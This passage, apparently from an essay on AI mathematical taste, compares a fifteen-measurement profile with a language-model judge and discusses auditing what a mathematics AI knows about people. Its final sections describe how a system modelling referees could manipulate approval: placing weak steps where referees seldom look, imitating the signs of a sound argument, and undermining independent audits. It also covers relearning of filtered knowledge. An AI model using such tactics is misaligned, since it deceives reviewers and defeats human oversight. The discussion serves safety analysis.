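The program describes each theorem by fifteen measurements, all of which it can make as soon as someone has proved the theorem. Five concern the statement: its length and how many hypotheses and other inputs of various kinds it has. Four concern the proof: its length relative to the statement, its total size with every earlier result written out, the depth of the chain of results beneath it, and how widely it draws on different areas of mathematics. For this last measurement, if a fraction pₖ of the results that the theorem uses come from area k, the program calculates

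H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

This is 0 if they all come from one area, 1 if they come equally from two, and 2 if they come equally from four.

The other six measurements rely on language models. Four measure surprise, meaning how low a probability a model gives to the statement's text, either alone or after the preceding text in the file. Two measure novelty, meaning how little the theorem resembles earlier results or the results its proof uses.

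The program converts each of a theorem's fifteen measurements to a percentile within the theorem's area, multiplies each percentile by a weight, and adds the products to get a score. Gangloff chose the weights that best predicted people's choices in four-fifths of the files and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every file had been used for testing.

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen singled-out theorem scores higher than a randomly chosen theorem that nobody singled out. Suppose an area has two singled-out theorems, with scores 5 and 2, and three others, with scores 4, 1 and 0. The singled-out theorem has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

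The competing method is a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which rates from 0 to 9 how significant working mathematicians would consider a theorem, without seeing the theorem's name.

### Features against the judge

| AUROC within each area of Mathlib | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
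| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Statement measurements only | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| Proof measurements only | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| All fifteen measurements | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, given the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Fifteen measurements and judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The fifteen measurements combined predicted mathematicians' choices better than any one of them did, and better than the judge did from the statement alone. When the judge was also given the proof, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it did about as well as the measurements on marked and named theorems and better by 0.045 on listed ones.

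This is a respectable result for a weighted sum, but the comparison favours the measurements because Gangloff fitted their weights to examples of each kind of choice, while the judge had no examples and answered a general question about significance. The judge and the 70-billion-parameter model that Gangloff used as a check are both open models from 2024. Stronger models might do better, though in *A Matter of Interest* the models best at mathematics were not the best at reproducing people's ratings.

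Marked theorems make up about 1.35% of the total, so an area with 10,000 theorems would have about 135 of them. With an AUROC of 0.783, an average of 21.7% of the unmarked theorems, or more than 2,100, would score higher than a marked one. A system could use such a score to discard most of what it proves, but someone reading down the list from the top would still find a great many unmarked theorems.

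We shouldn't expect any method to predict mathematicians' judgements perfectly, because those judgements shift. Sa and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 15 mathematicians rated the beauty of 60 equations, then rated them again two or three weeks later on a coarser scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.61.

The judge's lead was about the same on every list, and on named theorems the judge trailed. If the lead came from remembering famous statements, it should have been greatest on the lists of landmarks and should have disappeared on the undergraduate curriculum. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning what mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. The canon is a fact about mathematicians, and no measurement of a theorem and its proof contains it. The measurements also don't record how long a problem was open, which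 is part of the reason people value Fermat's Last Theorem. A builder could add this from a list such as Bloom's, but that list is also a record of human interest.

In the table, how much later theorems use a result predicts people's choices poorly, and adding this information to the fifteen measurements changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. So for theorems in Mathlib, a system that must choose early loses little by choosing as soon as the proof is finished. Use may count for little here because the recorded choices are about which results people put forward, and those often come at the end of a line of argument. Goldfeld's view that Fermat's theorem matters less than the theorem behind it suggests that use should count for more.

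### Common taste and individual taste

If people who single out theorems in different ways care about the same things, one set of weights should predict all of their choices. Gangloff fitted a common set to the three records together, then calculated how much of the predictable signal each record keeps when the common weights replace its own:

share = (AUROC with common weights − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

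For marked theorems, this is (0.758 − 0.5) ÷ (0.783 − 0.5), or about 91%. For listed theorems it is 99%, and for named theorems 98%.

These percentages are inflated because each record helped set the common weights it was compared with. Weights fitted only to the lists have an AUROC of 0.737 on marked theorems, and weights fitted only to named theorems have 0.706. The same formula then gives shares of about 84% and 73%. The agreement is still substantial, but marking the main results in a file is a slightly different task from compiling a list of famous theorems.

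The formula also leaves out any part of taste that the fifteen measurements can't capture. If two mathematicians disagree about which of two equally long and deep theorems is more beautiful, their disagreement doesn't lower the share.

The common weights favour theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results, draw on several areas, and spell out their hypotheses. They penalise theorems whose statements a general language model rates as unlikely. According to the preprint's main text, the weights also penalise a theorem for resembling the results its proof uses, but the signs in the appendix imply the opposite. The preprint has a single author, who used AI tools for much of the code and some of the drafting and reports having checked the output. Until someone else repeats the work, the broad pattern deserves more trust than the details.

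Weights fitted separately to each area, such as algebra or probability, predicted worse than weights fitted to all areas together. The difference was 0.019 for marked theorems and similar for the others, and about thirty categories of research papers gave much the same result. This is partly because an area with fewer theorems gives noisier weights, and partly because the percentiles remove some differences between areas in advance, such as one area having longer proofs than another. The result doesn't contradict Gowers's contrast between cultures, because the test didn't measure the rules of thumb that hold combinatorics together.

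Individual mathematicians have their own tastes. Gangloff studied which of their results 500 prolific mathematicians chose to state in their papers' introductions. He split each mathematician's papers into two halves and calculated how the mathematician's weights in each half differed from everyone's. The differences in the two halves had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the same field and about 0.01 for halves from two different mathematicians.

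The effect is real but small. Using an author's own weights raised the AUROC on that author's other papers by only 0.008. Part of this may come from how people present their work, since some like to open with their hardest theorem and others with their most readable one. A system built to satisfy mathematicians in general would therefore gain little from modelling them individually, at least with measurements this coarse.

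### Metamath, HOL Light and research papers

Agreement within Mathlib might only show that its contributors learned from one another. Gangloff therefore tried the common weights on the libraries of two other systems: Metamath, a proof assistant with a very small logic, and HOL Light, a long-established system with a different logic from Lean's. Five of the measurements work in all three libraries and need no language model: statement length, number of hypotheses, proof length relative to the statement, depth, and range of areas.

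| Theorems singled out | Number | Weights from Mathlib | Library's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, 100 famous theorems | 74 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 138 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, textbook cited | 2,285 | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| Metamath, other names | 1,317 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, 100 famous theorems | 27 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 55 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
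| HOL Light, other names | 90 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

Weights from Mathlib do nearly as well as Metamath's own on the famous theorems, and better than either library's own on theorems named after people. Gangloff takes this as a sign that the common taste is more than one community's habit. But all three communities formalised theorems from the same list, Wiedijk's 100 famous theorems, and names such as Lagrange's theorem come from a history they share. The transfer shows that the same famous theorems have deep proofs whichever logic they are written in. It is much weaker evidence that communities choosing independently would single out the same results.

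With the weights from Mathlib, the score does worse than guessing on the rows for other names, with an AUROC of 0.416. Most of these results in Metamath are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the weights tend to rank them below ordinary theorems. A score that rewards long and deep proofs cannot recognise a fact that matters because many other results depend on it.

Choices in ordinary research papers are even harder to predict. Gangloff took 20,144 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2010 and 2018 and tried to predict which of each paper's results appeared in its introduction. Measurements of the statement had an AUROC of only 0.529, barely better than chance, while measurements of the proof had 0.626 and the judge had 0.669. The drop has two likely causes. Informal proofs often don't specify which earlier results they use, so the program can't measure their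 depth properly. The comparison is also stricter, because Gangloff compared a paper's main theorem with the other propositions in the same paper, not with every small lemma in an area.

### Forecasting what people will choose later

A program might rank famous theorems highly because they are already famous. Their fame could have led people to rewrite them more carefully in Mathlib, and the language models have certainly read about them. To rule this out, Gangloff used Mathlib's revision history to fit weights to the lists as they stood at four dates between January 2024 and July 2025. The program then ranked the theorems that were not yet on any list. Its AUROCs for predicting which of these people would later add were between 0.80 and 0.85, and the judge's were between 0.85 and 0.89.

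This is a forecast of which classic results a library will eventually list. The later additions that the judge ranked highest included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which mathematicians had valued for decades before anyone formalised them.

Citations are a better record of choices about new work. Mathematicians who cite a theorem have often used it in a proof. Otherwise, according to *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020), they cite mainly to persuade readers that the problem and the results are interesting, deep and significant. Gangloff searched later papers for citations of particular results, such as "Theorem 3.2 of [12]", and compared the cited results with the uncited ones in the paper that contains them.

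| Predictor of later citation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fifteen-measurement approach, adapted to papers | 0.569 |
| Judge | 0.591 |
| Both | 0.601 |
| Authors' own choices (stated in the introduction, and called a theorem, proposition or lemma) | 0.625 |

The authors' presentation was the best guide to what others would cite. That may be because authors judge their work well, or because many people read only the introduction. The labels are also noisy, because the program had to reconstruct each paper's numbering. In a check, it matched a citation to a result of the right kind 64% of the time, compared with 35% for random matching.

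The clearest evidence that the predictors don't merely rely on memorization comes from 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the language models used were released. In predicting which results authors put in the introduction, the judge had an AUROC of 0.702 on these papers, slightly higher than on the old ones. The measurements had an AUROC of 0.590 on the new papers, and 0.587 with weights fitted to the old ones.

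*COMPOSE* (Busbib and Werman, 2026) describes a system that starts from one published paper and writes a theorem that a future paper might contain. The system builds two graphs. The first links the paper to the most relevant papers it cites and to the theorems in them. The second matches those theorems to the closest results in Mathlib and adds the results that these depend on. Neural networks encode both graphs, and a language model trained on mathematics uses the encodings to write a new claim.

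Busbib and Werman's test used about 2,000 starting papers and a pool of 47,000 papers from late 2024 and 2025. A separate model ranked the pool by similarity to each generated claim. In 50.8% of cases, the ten most similar papers included one that cited the starting paper. The figure fell to 39.0% without Mathlib and to 13.5% without the citations.

Thus the citation record was far more useful for this purpose than the logical structure. However, the test favors citation data because it defines success by citations. Busbib and Werman also trained the ranking model on the same pool, teaching it to place papers with overlapping citations close together. A hit shows that the claim landed among papers that grew out of the same literature, not that it stated the later paper's theorem. Busbib and Werman did not check the claims with a proof assistant, so some may be false.

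Even a perfect version would predict where mathematicians are heading, fads included.

### Definitions and near-duplicates

Mathlib's file descriptions also list main definitions, 2,735 out of about 43,300, and the approach used above for theorems barely works on them. Measurements available when someone writes a definition predict whether it is listed with an AUROC of 0.609, where 0.5 is chance. The judge reaches 0.549, and weights fitted to theorems reach 0.522 when applied to definitions. The best single predictor is the amount of later work that uses the definition, with an AUROC of 0.677.

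Gangloff then checked whether the form of a definition helps to predict its later use. A program predicted which of the 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would be among the most used in the 2026 version. Once the program took into account how much each definition was already used, the other measurements did not improve its predictions.

This supports Collas's argument, also suggested by the Legendre symbol, that a definition's worth lies in what people build with it. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep a new definition provisionally, try using it, and judge it by the results. A mathematics-only system could do that without asking anyone, but it would learn which definitions are useful to itself, not necessarily to mathematicians.

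Choosing how to state a theorem is also difficult. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even. A special case is that the sum of two multiples of 4 is even, and a generalisation is that the sum of two multiples of m is a multiple of m. Lean would accept all three, and someone has to decide which to keep.

To test this, Gangloff had a language model write specialisations, weakened versions, generalisations and trivial variants of theorems that people had singled out, and kept only the variants that an automatic prover could prove. This produced 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each. With trivial variants removed, the measurements ranked the original theorem first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% expected from random guessing.

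Almost all of that apparent success came from measuring how surprising a statement is after the text that precedes it in the file. Whoever wrote that text was leading up to the real theorem, so the real theorem fits best. Without this help, and with the trivial variants included, the measurements ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Even that small advantage depended on how the model that wrote the variants tended to write them. When Gangloff left specialisations out of the fitting, removed the input counts that help identify variants, and then tested on specialisations, the program ranked the real theorem higher in only 16% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

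### What written criteria leave out

Fifteen measurements describe very little of a theorem, so a longer list of criteria might predict choices better. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such lists predict preferences in several fields, including mathematics. Their mathematical data include which proposed additions Mathlib's maintainers accept, which changes they highlight in release notes, and which answers people accept on the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange.

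The researchers compared three predictors for each kind of choice. The first uses only checks a program can run, such as whether a proof passes a machine check. The second adds criteria written in words, which a language model applies. The third is a neural network trained directly on the texts and people's choices, and it is not required to explain its predictions. The researchers searched for criteria until new ones stopped helping, and tried to remove misleading clues.

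Checks of correctness predicted which answers people accepted hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.55, presumably because many of the rejected answers were also correct. The written criteria reached about 0.65. The most predictive written criteria were whether every step was justified and whether the argument was brief, clear and inevitable.

Across the mathematical tasks, the network found between 8% and 26% of the predictable signal that the written criteria missed. When Spangher and colleagues used both predictors to pick the best answer to a question, the network picked the accepted answer 6.7 percentage points more often than the written criteria did.

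They don't claim that the missing part is tacit knowledge, only that the other explanations they tested don't account for it. The choices they studied also depend on the writing as much as the mathematics, since a clumsy answer to a good question can lose to an elegant one. Still, the finding fits Sa's result that mathematicians agree on what is beautiful but disagree about why. To capture the missing part of the signal, a builder would need a model trained on human choices. Nobody could read that model as a list of reasons, so it would be harder to inspect than fifteen weights.

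### Whether the mathematics alone would have been enough

Gangloff's results might seem to show that a system can have taste without modelling people. If a weighted sum of simple measurements does as well as a language model trained on much of what people have written, the measurements may be all the system needs.

The weights are a human model, since Gangloff fitted them to human choices. They are a minimal version of the statistical profile described at the start. But a system could do without them. The depth of the chain of results beneath a theorem, with no fitting, has AUROCs of 0.725, 0.715 and 0.708 for marked, listed and named theorems. By the formula for shares, depth alone recovers 0.225 ÷ 0.283, or about 80%, of the signal that all fifteen measurements find for marked theorems, and about 65% and 63% for listed and named theorems. The only human input to this score is the decision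 to prefer deep theorems to shallow ones.

Some of the remaining signal comes from human text through the language models. When a listed theorem is paired with an unlisted one, the listed theorem has the less surprising statement in about 70% of pairs, which makes familiarity nearly as good a guide as depth. A mathematics-only system couldn't measure this, because the language model learned what is familiar from human text. Sa and colleagues mention a study in which students rated equations they already knew as more beautiful, so familiarity may partly measure exposure. The same measurement doesn't help identify marked theorems. The preprint gives no figure for Mathlib with all six language-model measurements removed. However, the proof measurements, only one of which needs a language model, have AUROCs of 0.744 to 0.758, and the five measurements used for Metamath and HOL Light need none.

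Human influence is harder to remove from the libraries. A theorem in Mathlib has a deep chain of results beneath it because somebody wanted that theorem enough to build the chain. Depth therefore partly reflects human interest, and a program that uses it is indirectly using people's choices. In a library that a machine had built for itself, the 300 layers of "P and P" described earlier would be among the deepest results. The range of areas a proof draws on also depends on people, because they decided how to divide Mathlib into directories.

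Shared textbooks are a problem here too. Gangloff calls agreement within one culture "intersubjectivity". Testing more groups helps only if they learned mathematics separately, and no formal library comes from a group that did.

Finally, somebody thought each of the 237,115 theorems worth writing down in Lean, including the unmarked ones, so the measurements rank only results that people had already selected. A system that invents its own mathematics has to choose from everything it can prove, most of which no person would bother to state. The test with machine-written variants came closest to that situation, and once the clue from the surrounding human text was removed, the measurements hardly distinguished the theorems people had kept from the variants.

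## Finding out what a mathematics system has learned about people

An auditor checking a laboratory's claim that its prover knows nothing about people can't rely on what the builders intended, because a capable learner may pick up things that nobody meant to teach it. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* states the goal as low mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a preference is equally likely to be yes or no, and we could learn the answer from the system's contents, those contents carry 1 bit about it.

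Nobody can calculate this figure for a large neural network, but the auditor can look at the training data and test the trained system. If a component is small enough, the auditor can also count how many bits it could hold.

### What each kind of training data contains

A system that starts from axioms alone, as Minimo does, receives very little information about people. The axioms reflect somebody's choices, including the choice to begin with counting, but a few lines of symbols can't convey much more than that. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly think that, outside mathematics, an AI trained in a program-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

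A formal library contains information about people that its proofs don't need. Lean would accept Fermat's little theorem under the name "thm1", but Mathlib's contributors give theorems descriptive names and add comments for other people. Gangloff counted 1,098 theorems whose comments name them after a person. Authors also tend to put the main results at the end of a file, by convention rather than logical necessity. A builder could replace every name and delete every comment without breaking a proof, but would have to keep the definitions, which show which ideas people thought worth naming.

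Research papers also contain opinions. Authors say in the introduction which results they are proudest of and in the acknowledgements who helped them, and their citations show whose work they read.

Web data also includes conversations between people. *OpenWebMath* (2023), by Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, describes a collection of 14.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 200 billion web pages. Its largest source is Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which supplies 18% of the documents. With Physics Forums, MathHelpForum and MathOverflow, the share is 27%, though forum pages are short and make up only about 14% of the text. The researchers removed users' profile pages, but students' questions and the replies still show what confuses people, how they ask for help and how they respond to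 correction.

Some of the collection isn't mathematics. Its most common sites include GradeSaver, which publishes study guides to novels, and GMAT Club, a forum for people applying to business schools. Paster and colleagues chose to keep some non-mathematical pages rather than lose mathematical ones, and about 12% of the documents fitted none of their technical subject categories. Newer collections are larger. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) lists FineMath 3+ at 32 billion tokens and a selection from MegaMath Web at 30 billion. Both come from Common Crawl, so they probably contain plenty of forum discussion too.

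*Llemma* (2023), by Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, combines the web pages with papers and code in a collection called Proof-Pile-2.

| Part of Proof-Pile-2 | Tokens | Share | Traces of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 29 billion | 53% | Introductions, thanks, remarks on other people's work |
| Web pages (OpenWebMath) | 15 billion | 27% | Questions, corrections, arguments |
| Code in Lean, Isabelle and Coq | 1.7 billion | 3% | Names, comments, choice of definitions |
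| Other code, mostly Python | 9.3 billion | 17% | Names, comments |

The papers come from an existing collection called RedPajama. Gangloff also used it and notes that it leaves out each paper's bibliography and preamble (the block of formatting commands at the top). This removes one of the best clues to who wrote a paper, but the acknowledgements and the discussion of earlier work remain.

A few of the formal data contain no prose, only pairs extracted from Mathlib, each consisting of the current goal in a proof and the proof's next step. Even these pairs use Mathlib's names for things.

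Azerbayev and colleagues trained Llemma on Proof-Pile-2, starting from Code Llama. Meta had made Code Llama by training its general language model, Llama 2, on another 500 billion tokens of code, and it hasn't disclosed Llama 2's training data. The final stage of Llemma's training also included 2% general text. So an auditor who inspected only the mathematical data would find out very little about what Llemma has learned about people, and would have to trace the model back to Llama 2.

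### What the strongest provers were trained on

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepMind describes it as a pre-trained language model that improved by searching for proofs in Lean and learning from the ones it found. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean for it to practise on. The search needs no human examples, but the pre-trained model and the practice problems both came from what people had written.

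Less is public about the 2026 systems. Claude, which proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, is a general language model, and OpenAI hasn't named the model behind its October results. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a breakdown of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how, or how much. As far as an outsider can tell, none of the strongest provers is a mathematics-only system.

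### Training without names and comments

An auditor can train the same system twice, once on a library as people wrote it and once on a copy with placeholders for names and no comments. The auditor then compares how well the two versions pick out the theorems that mathematicians valued. If the AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.70, say, the first version was relying heavily on the names and comments. If it hardly falls, they weren't needed. Neither result would show that the second version knows nothing about people, because the copy keeps their definitions and their choice of theorems.

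Gangloff replaced theorem names with a placeholder before any language model saw them, since a name like "fermat_little" reveals how famous a theorem is. He doesn't report results with the names left in, so we don't know how much they would have helped. A model that has read textbooks can still recognise Fermat's little theorem from its statement, so the names have to be missing during training.

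His other checks give some idea of how much such traces matter. Giving the program each theorem's position in its file raised the AUROC by at most 0.01. When he considered only theorems with comments, the AUROCs fell by 0.05 to 0.08, presumably because part of the original success came from distinguishing documented theorems from undocumented ones. Human text mattered most in the test with machine-written variants, described earlier.

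### Asking the system to predict what people do

An auditor could also give the system anonymous papers and ask who wrote them and which of their results later papers will cite, or ask which proposed additions to Mathlib its maintainers will accept.

Programs built to identify who wrote a paper can often do so. Shawndra Hill and Foster Provost (2003), in *The Myth of the Double-Blind Review?*, correctly identified who wrote physics papers 40% to 45% of the time from the papers' citations alone, mainly because people cite themselves. Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a neural network on the text of papers and the names in their bibliographies. With up to 2,000 possible authors, it attributed as many as 73% of papers correctly.

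We can convert that accuracy into bits. If M authors are equally likely and a program is wrong a fraction e of the time, an inequality due to Robert Fano says that the information it has about the author is at least

log₂ M − H(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With M = 2,000 and e = 0.27, this is 10.97 − 0.84 − 2.96, or about 7 bits per paper, out of the 11 needed to name the author with certainty.

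These programs learned from papers with the authors' names attached, so they show that papers contain the information, but not that a prover trained on the same papers would extract it. Some of it would remain if the prose were removed. Gangloff measured small individual tastes, and the most stable was how strongly an author's choices follow the depth of the chain of results beneath a theorem. This had a correlation of 0.46 between two halves of an author's papers, which is far too weak to pick one author out of 500, but the taste is present in the mathematics itself.

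Predicting which theorems people value is a poor test, on its own, of what a system has learned about people. On Mathlib's marked theorems, depth alone predicts almost as well as Gangloff's language-model judge does from the statements, so the test would barely distinguish the judge from a program that counts layers. Questions about authorship or acceptance should distinguish them better, since depth carries little information about either.

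Test questions can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on four-option biology questions and found that always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They used a version that left out the questions other language models could answer from the options alone. A test of knowledge about people would need the same filtering.

### Looking inside the system

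A system can fail all of these tests and still contain the knowledge, if that knowledge doesn't show up in its output. The auditor can look for it directly with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity as it processes thousands of theorems. The probe tries to predict some fact about people, such as whether a theorem bears a person's name. It might succeed only because such theorems are deeper than average, so the auditor should compare theorems of similar depth. The auditor should also try the same probe on a network with random weights, to check whether its success depends on what the system learned in training.

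A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the system uses it. To test this, the auditor could erase the relevant pattern of activity and see whether the system's choices change. An unsuccessful probe shows less, because it tests only for facts the auditor thought of, and only in a form simple enough for a small classifier to find.

Work on removing dangerous knowledge from models gives another reason for caution. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on an unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that the retrained models appear ignorant of the subject when questioned directly, but that further training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the subject, quickly brought the knowledge back.

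We think the best available test is to measure how fast the system learns about people. The auditor briefly trains a copy of it on facts about human behaviour, and does the same with a network of the same size that has only seen axioms and its own proofs. If the first learns much faster, it probably had some of the knowledge already. A better reasoner may learn any new subject faster, but the auditor could correct for this by also teaching both networks something neither has met, such as the rules of an invented game.

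### Whether knowledge left out of training stays out

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of key terms and flagged documents containing at least two of them. In the strictest version they deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the main training collection. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

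When the models had to assess each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject with up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models treated with earlier methods, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

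The filtered models still did well on a set of 1,000 questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer to each one. Filtering removes what a model would have remembered, but doesn't affect its ability to understand what it reads later.

A subject's breadth alone doesn't prevent filtering from working. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical content, a much broader subject than the biology of weapons, and found that the filtering became more effective as the models grew.

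We still doubt that anyone could filter out knowledge of people in this way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training data. It has worked less well against broad tendencies such as writing abusive text, and models trained without such text were sometimes easier to trick. Some knowledge of people is precise, such as who runs a certain laboratory, and a filter could probably remove that. But a model could learn from almost any conversation to expect that people like praise, get tired and trust confident writing.

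No list of key terms would find all of that. Most written proofs use the word "we", from which a learner can infer that the writer expects a reader. A filter strict enough to remove every trace of a reader would delete nearly all of the papers and web pages in Proof-Pile-2, leaving little besides stripped formal code.

Relearning would also be cheap, because text about people is free and plentiful. A prover that searched the literature to check whether its result was new would find some in the papers' introductions. By contrast, the biology data that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and they think the difficulty of obtaining such data may be the main obstacle for an attacker.

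Training only on formal mathematics therefore seems more promising than removing material about people from a general corpus, but there is much less data for it. Proof-Pile-2 contains 1.7 billion tokens of Lean, Isabelle and Coq, about 1/330 of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their fairly weak models. The 30 million lines of Lean from the Fermat and Riemann proofs would help, but Claude wrote most or all of them, and its choice of names and lemmas owes a good deal to human text. Avoiding that influence would require a system that generates most of its own training material.

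### How much fifteen weights can hold

For a small component, the auditor can set a limit without any experiment. Let P stand for everything there is to know about people, W for the fifteen weights in Gangloff's profile, and D for the rest of the system. The information in the whole system splits into two parts:

I(P; D, W) = I(P; D) + I(P; W | D)

The first term on the right is what the rest of the system reveals about people. The second is what the weights add for someone who already has the rest, and it can't be larger than the number of bits needed to write the weights down. Fifteen weights at 32 bits each take 480 bits, so

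I(P; D, W) ≤ I(P; D) + 480

This is 60 bytes, about as much as a short sentence of plain text. The true amount is surely smaller, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of theorems unchanged, so some of the bits make no difference. Gangloff adds that only the signs of the weights can be interpreted with confidence. The data determine the sign for 13 of the 15 weights, which amounts to 13 bits.

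The same calculation is useless for the language-model judge. It has about 32 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each come to 512 billion bits, roughly a billion times the limit for the profile. Most of that capacity may have nothing to do with people, but we can't tell by counting parameters.

If the judge stays outside the prover, as in OMNI, and passes on only ratings from 0 to 9, each rating carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Rating all 237,115 of Mathlib's handwritten theorems would therefore give the prover at most about 790,000 bits, which is about 1,600 times the limit for the weights but far less than the judge contains. The 790,000-bit limit applies only to the prover, so anyone assessing the prover and the judge as one system has to include all of the judge.

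The figure of 480 bits leaves out the language models that produce six of the fifteen measurements. Two of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the system runs the models itself, they belong to D, and the first term becomes enormous. For the small bound to hold, a builder would have to use the other nine measurements, or others like them. The bound also leaves out the choice of measurements, which reflects Gangloff's own ideas about mathematics. If he had picked them from 30 candidates, his choice would add at most 30 bits, because 30 candidates have 2³⁰ subsets.

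The limit rises if the builder refits the weights every week to mathematicians' recent choices and the system keeps the old versions. After ten years, the limit would be 520 × 480, or about 250,000 bits.

An auditor also can't tell from the number of bits what information they hold. Just 33 bits can single out one person among eight billion, and 480 bits could hold a password. Fitting weights to rankings of theorems is very unlikely to store anything like that. But a system that could set its own weights might use them for something else, as EURISKO's heuristic did with its record of discoveries, so the auditor needs to know how the weights were set as well as how many there are.

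Finally, the bound does not limit how much the system can infer from the information it already has. The amount of information about people in Mathlib's definitions and theorems does not depend on the system learning from it. A weak learner might extract almost none of that information, but a much stronger one might use the same data to infer a good deal about the people who built the library.

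## What a model of mathematicians could be used for, and how much that matters

If an auditor finds that a mathematics system contains a lot of information about mathematicians, whether that is a problem depends on what the system could do with it. The system can use the knowledge that topologists enjoy unexpected links between fields to choose better theorems, but it can also use the knowledge that a certain editor seldom reads past the introduction to get a bad paper published.

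Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons for avoiding human models. They had very capable general systems in mind, so the reasons may not all carry over to mathematics. Most of them apply to a model of mathematicians as agents, but hardly at all to a set of fifteen weights.

### What a fuller model would contain

Gangloff's profile includes the length of a proof and the depth of the results it relies on, among other things, but nothing about any person. A system that predicted how mathematicians would react to new work would need much more information. The list below is our own, and everything on it can be used honestly or dishonestly.

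| What the system knows | How it could help mathematics | How it could win undeserved approval |
|---|---|---|
| What referees accept | Fill in the step a referee would ask about | Put the weak step where referees seldom look |
| Whom people trust | Find the right specialist to check an argument | Get a famous name attached before anyone has checked it |
| What persuades an expert | Explain a proof in terms its readers already use | Imitate the signs of a sound argument |
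| How credit and funding move | Leave a doctoral student's problem alone | Favour results that suit whoever awards the next grant |

The signs of a sound argument are easier to imitate than one might expect. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe a "smell test" that experienced mathematicians apply, perhaps unconsciously, before they check any steps. An argument passes if it explains why the result is true and makes clear which parts are hard and which are routine. The test has worked well because people who lack the necessary insight usually write papers with visible faults.

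AI weakens that connection. Klowden and Tao point out that AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain an elementary mistake, such as a claim that all odd numbers are prime. They attribute this to training that rewards resemblance to correct proofs. Such training doesn't require a model of referees, but a system that modelled how the smell test works could pass it more reliably. Meanwhile, mathematicians are relying on the test more, because papers have grown so long that often nobody checks them line by line unless the result is especially prominent.

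### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. People try it on made-up cities, and its designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments. If the system knows only about transport, this is fairly good evidence that the designs are good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the designs may look good partly because the system fitted them to that model. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits.

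The same thing can happen with theorems. Suppose 10% of the results a system might report are important. Experts recognise 80% of the important ones and mistake 10% of the others for important. Out of 1,000 results, they approve 80 important ones and 90 unimportant ones, so their approval raises the chance that a result is important from 10% to 47%. Now suppose the experts are just as careful, but the system learns to present results so appealingly that they approve all the important ones and 60% of the rest. They then approve 100 important results and 540 unimportant ones, and their approval raises the chance only to about 16%.

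A fifteen-weight profile causes a mild version of this problem. A system that uses it will favour theorems with long proofs and deep chains of earlier results. If an auditor is impressed by the same things, their approval adds little. But the auditor can ask about something the profile doesn't measure, such as whether the theorem answers a question anyone has asked. The profile also can't help the system tailor its wording to the auditor, because it contains nothing about how readers respond to wording.

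Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models doesn't make audits fully independent. If people keep rejecting and adjusting versions of a system, they may end up with one whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure from a reward inside the system, because it acts less often. A laboratory might compare twenty versions in a year, while a single training run could score millions of results.

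### Bugs, manipulation and imagined referees

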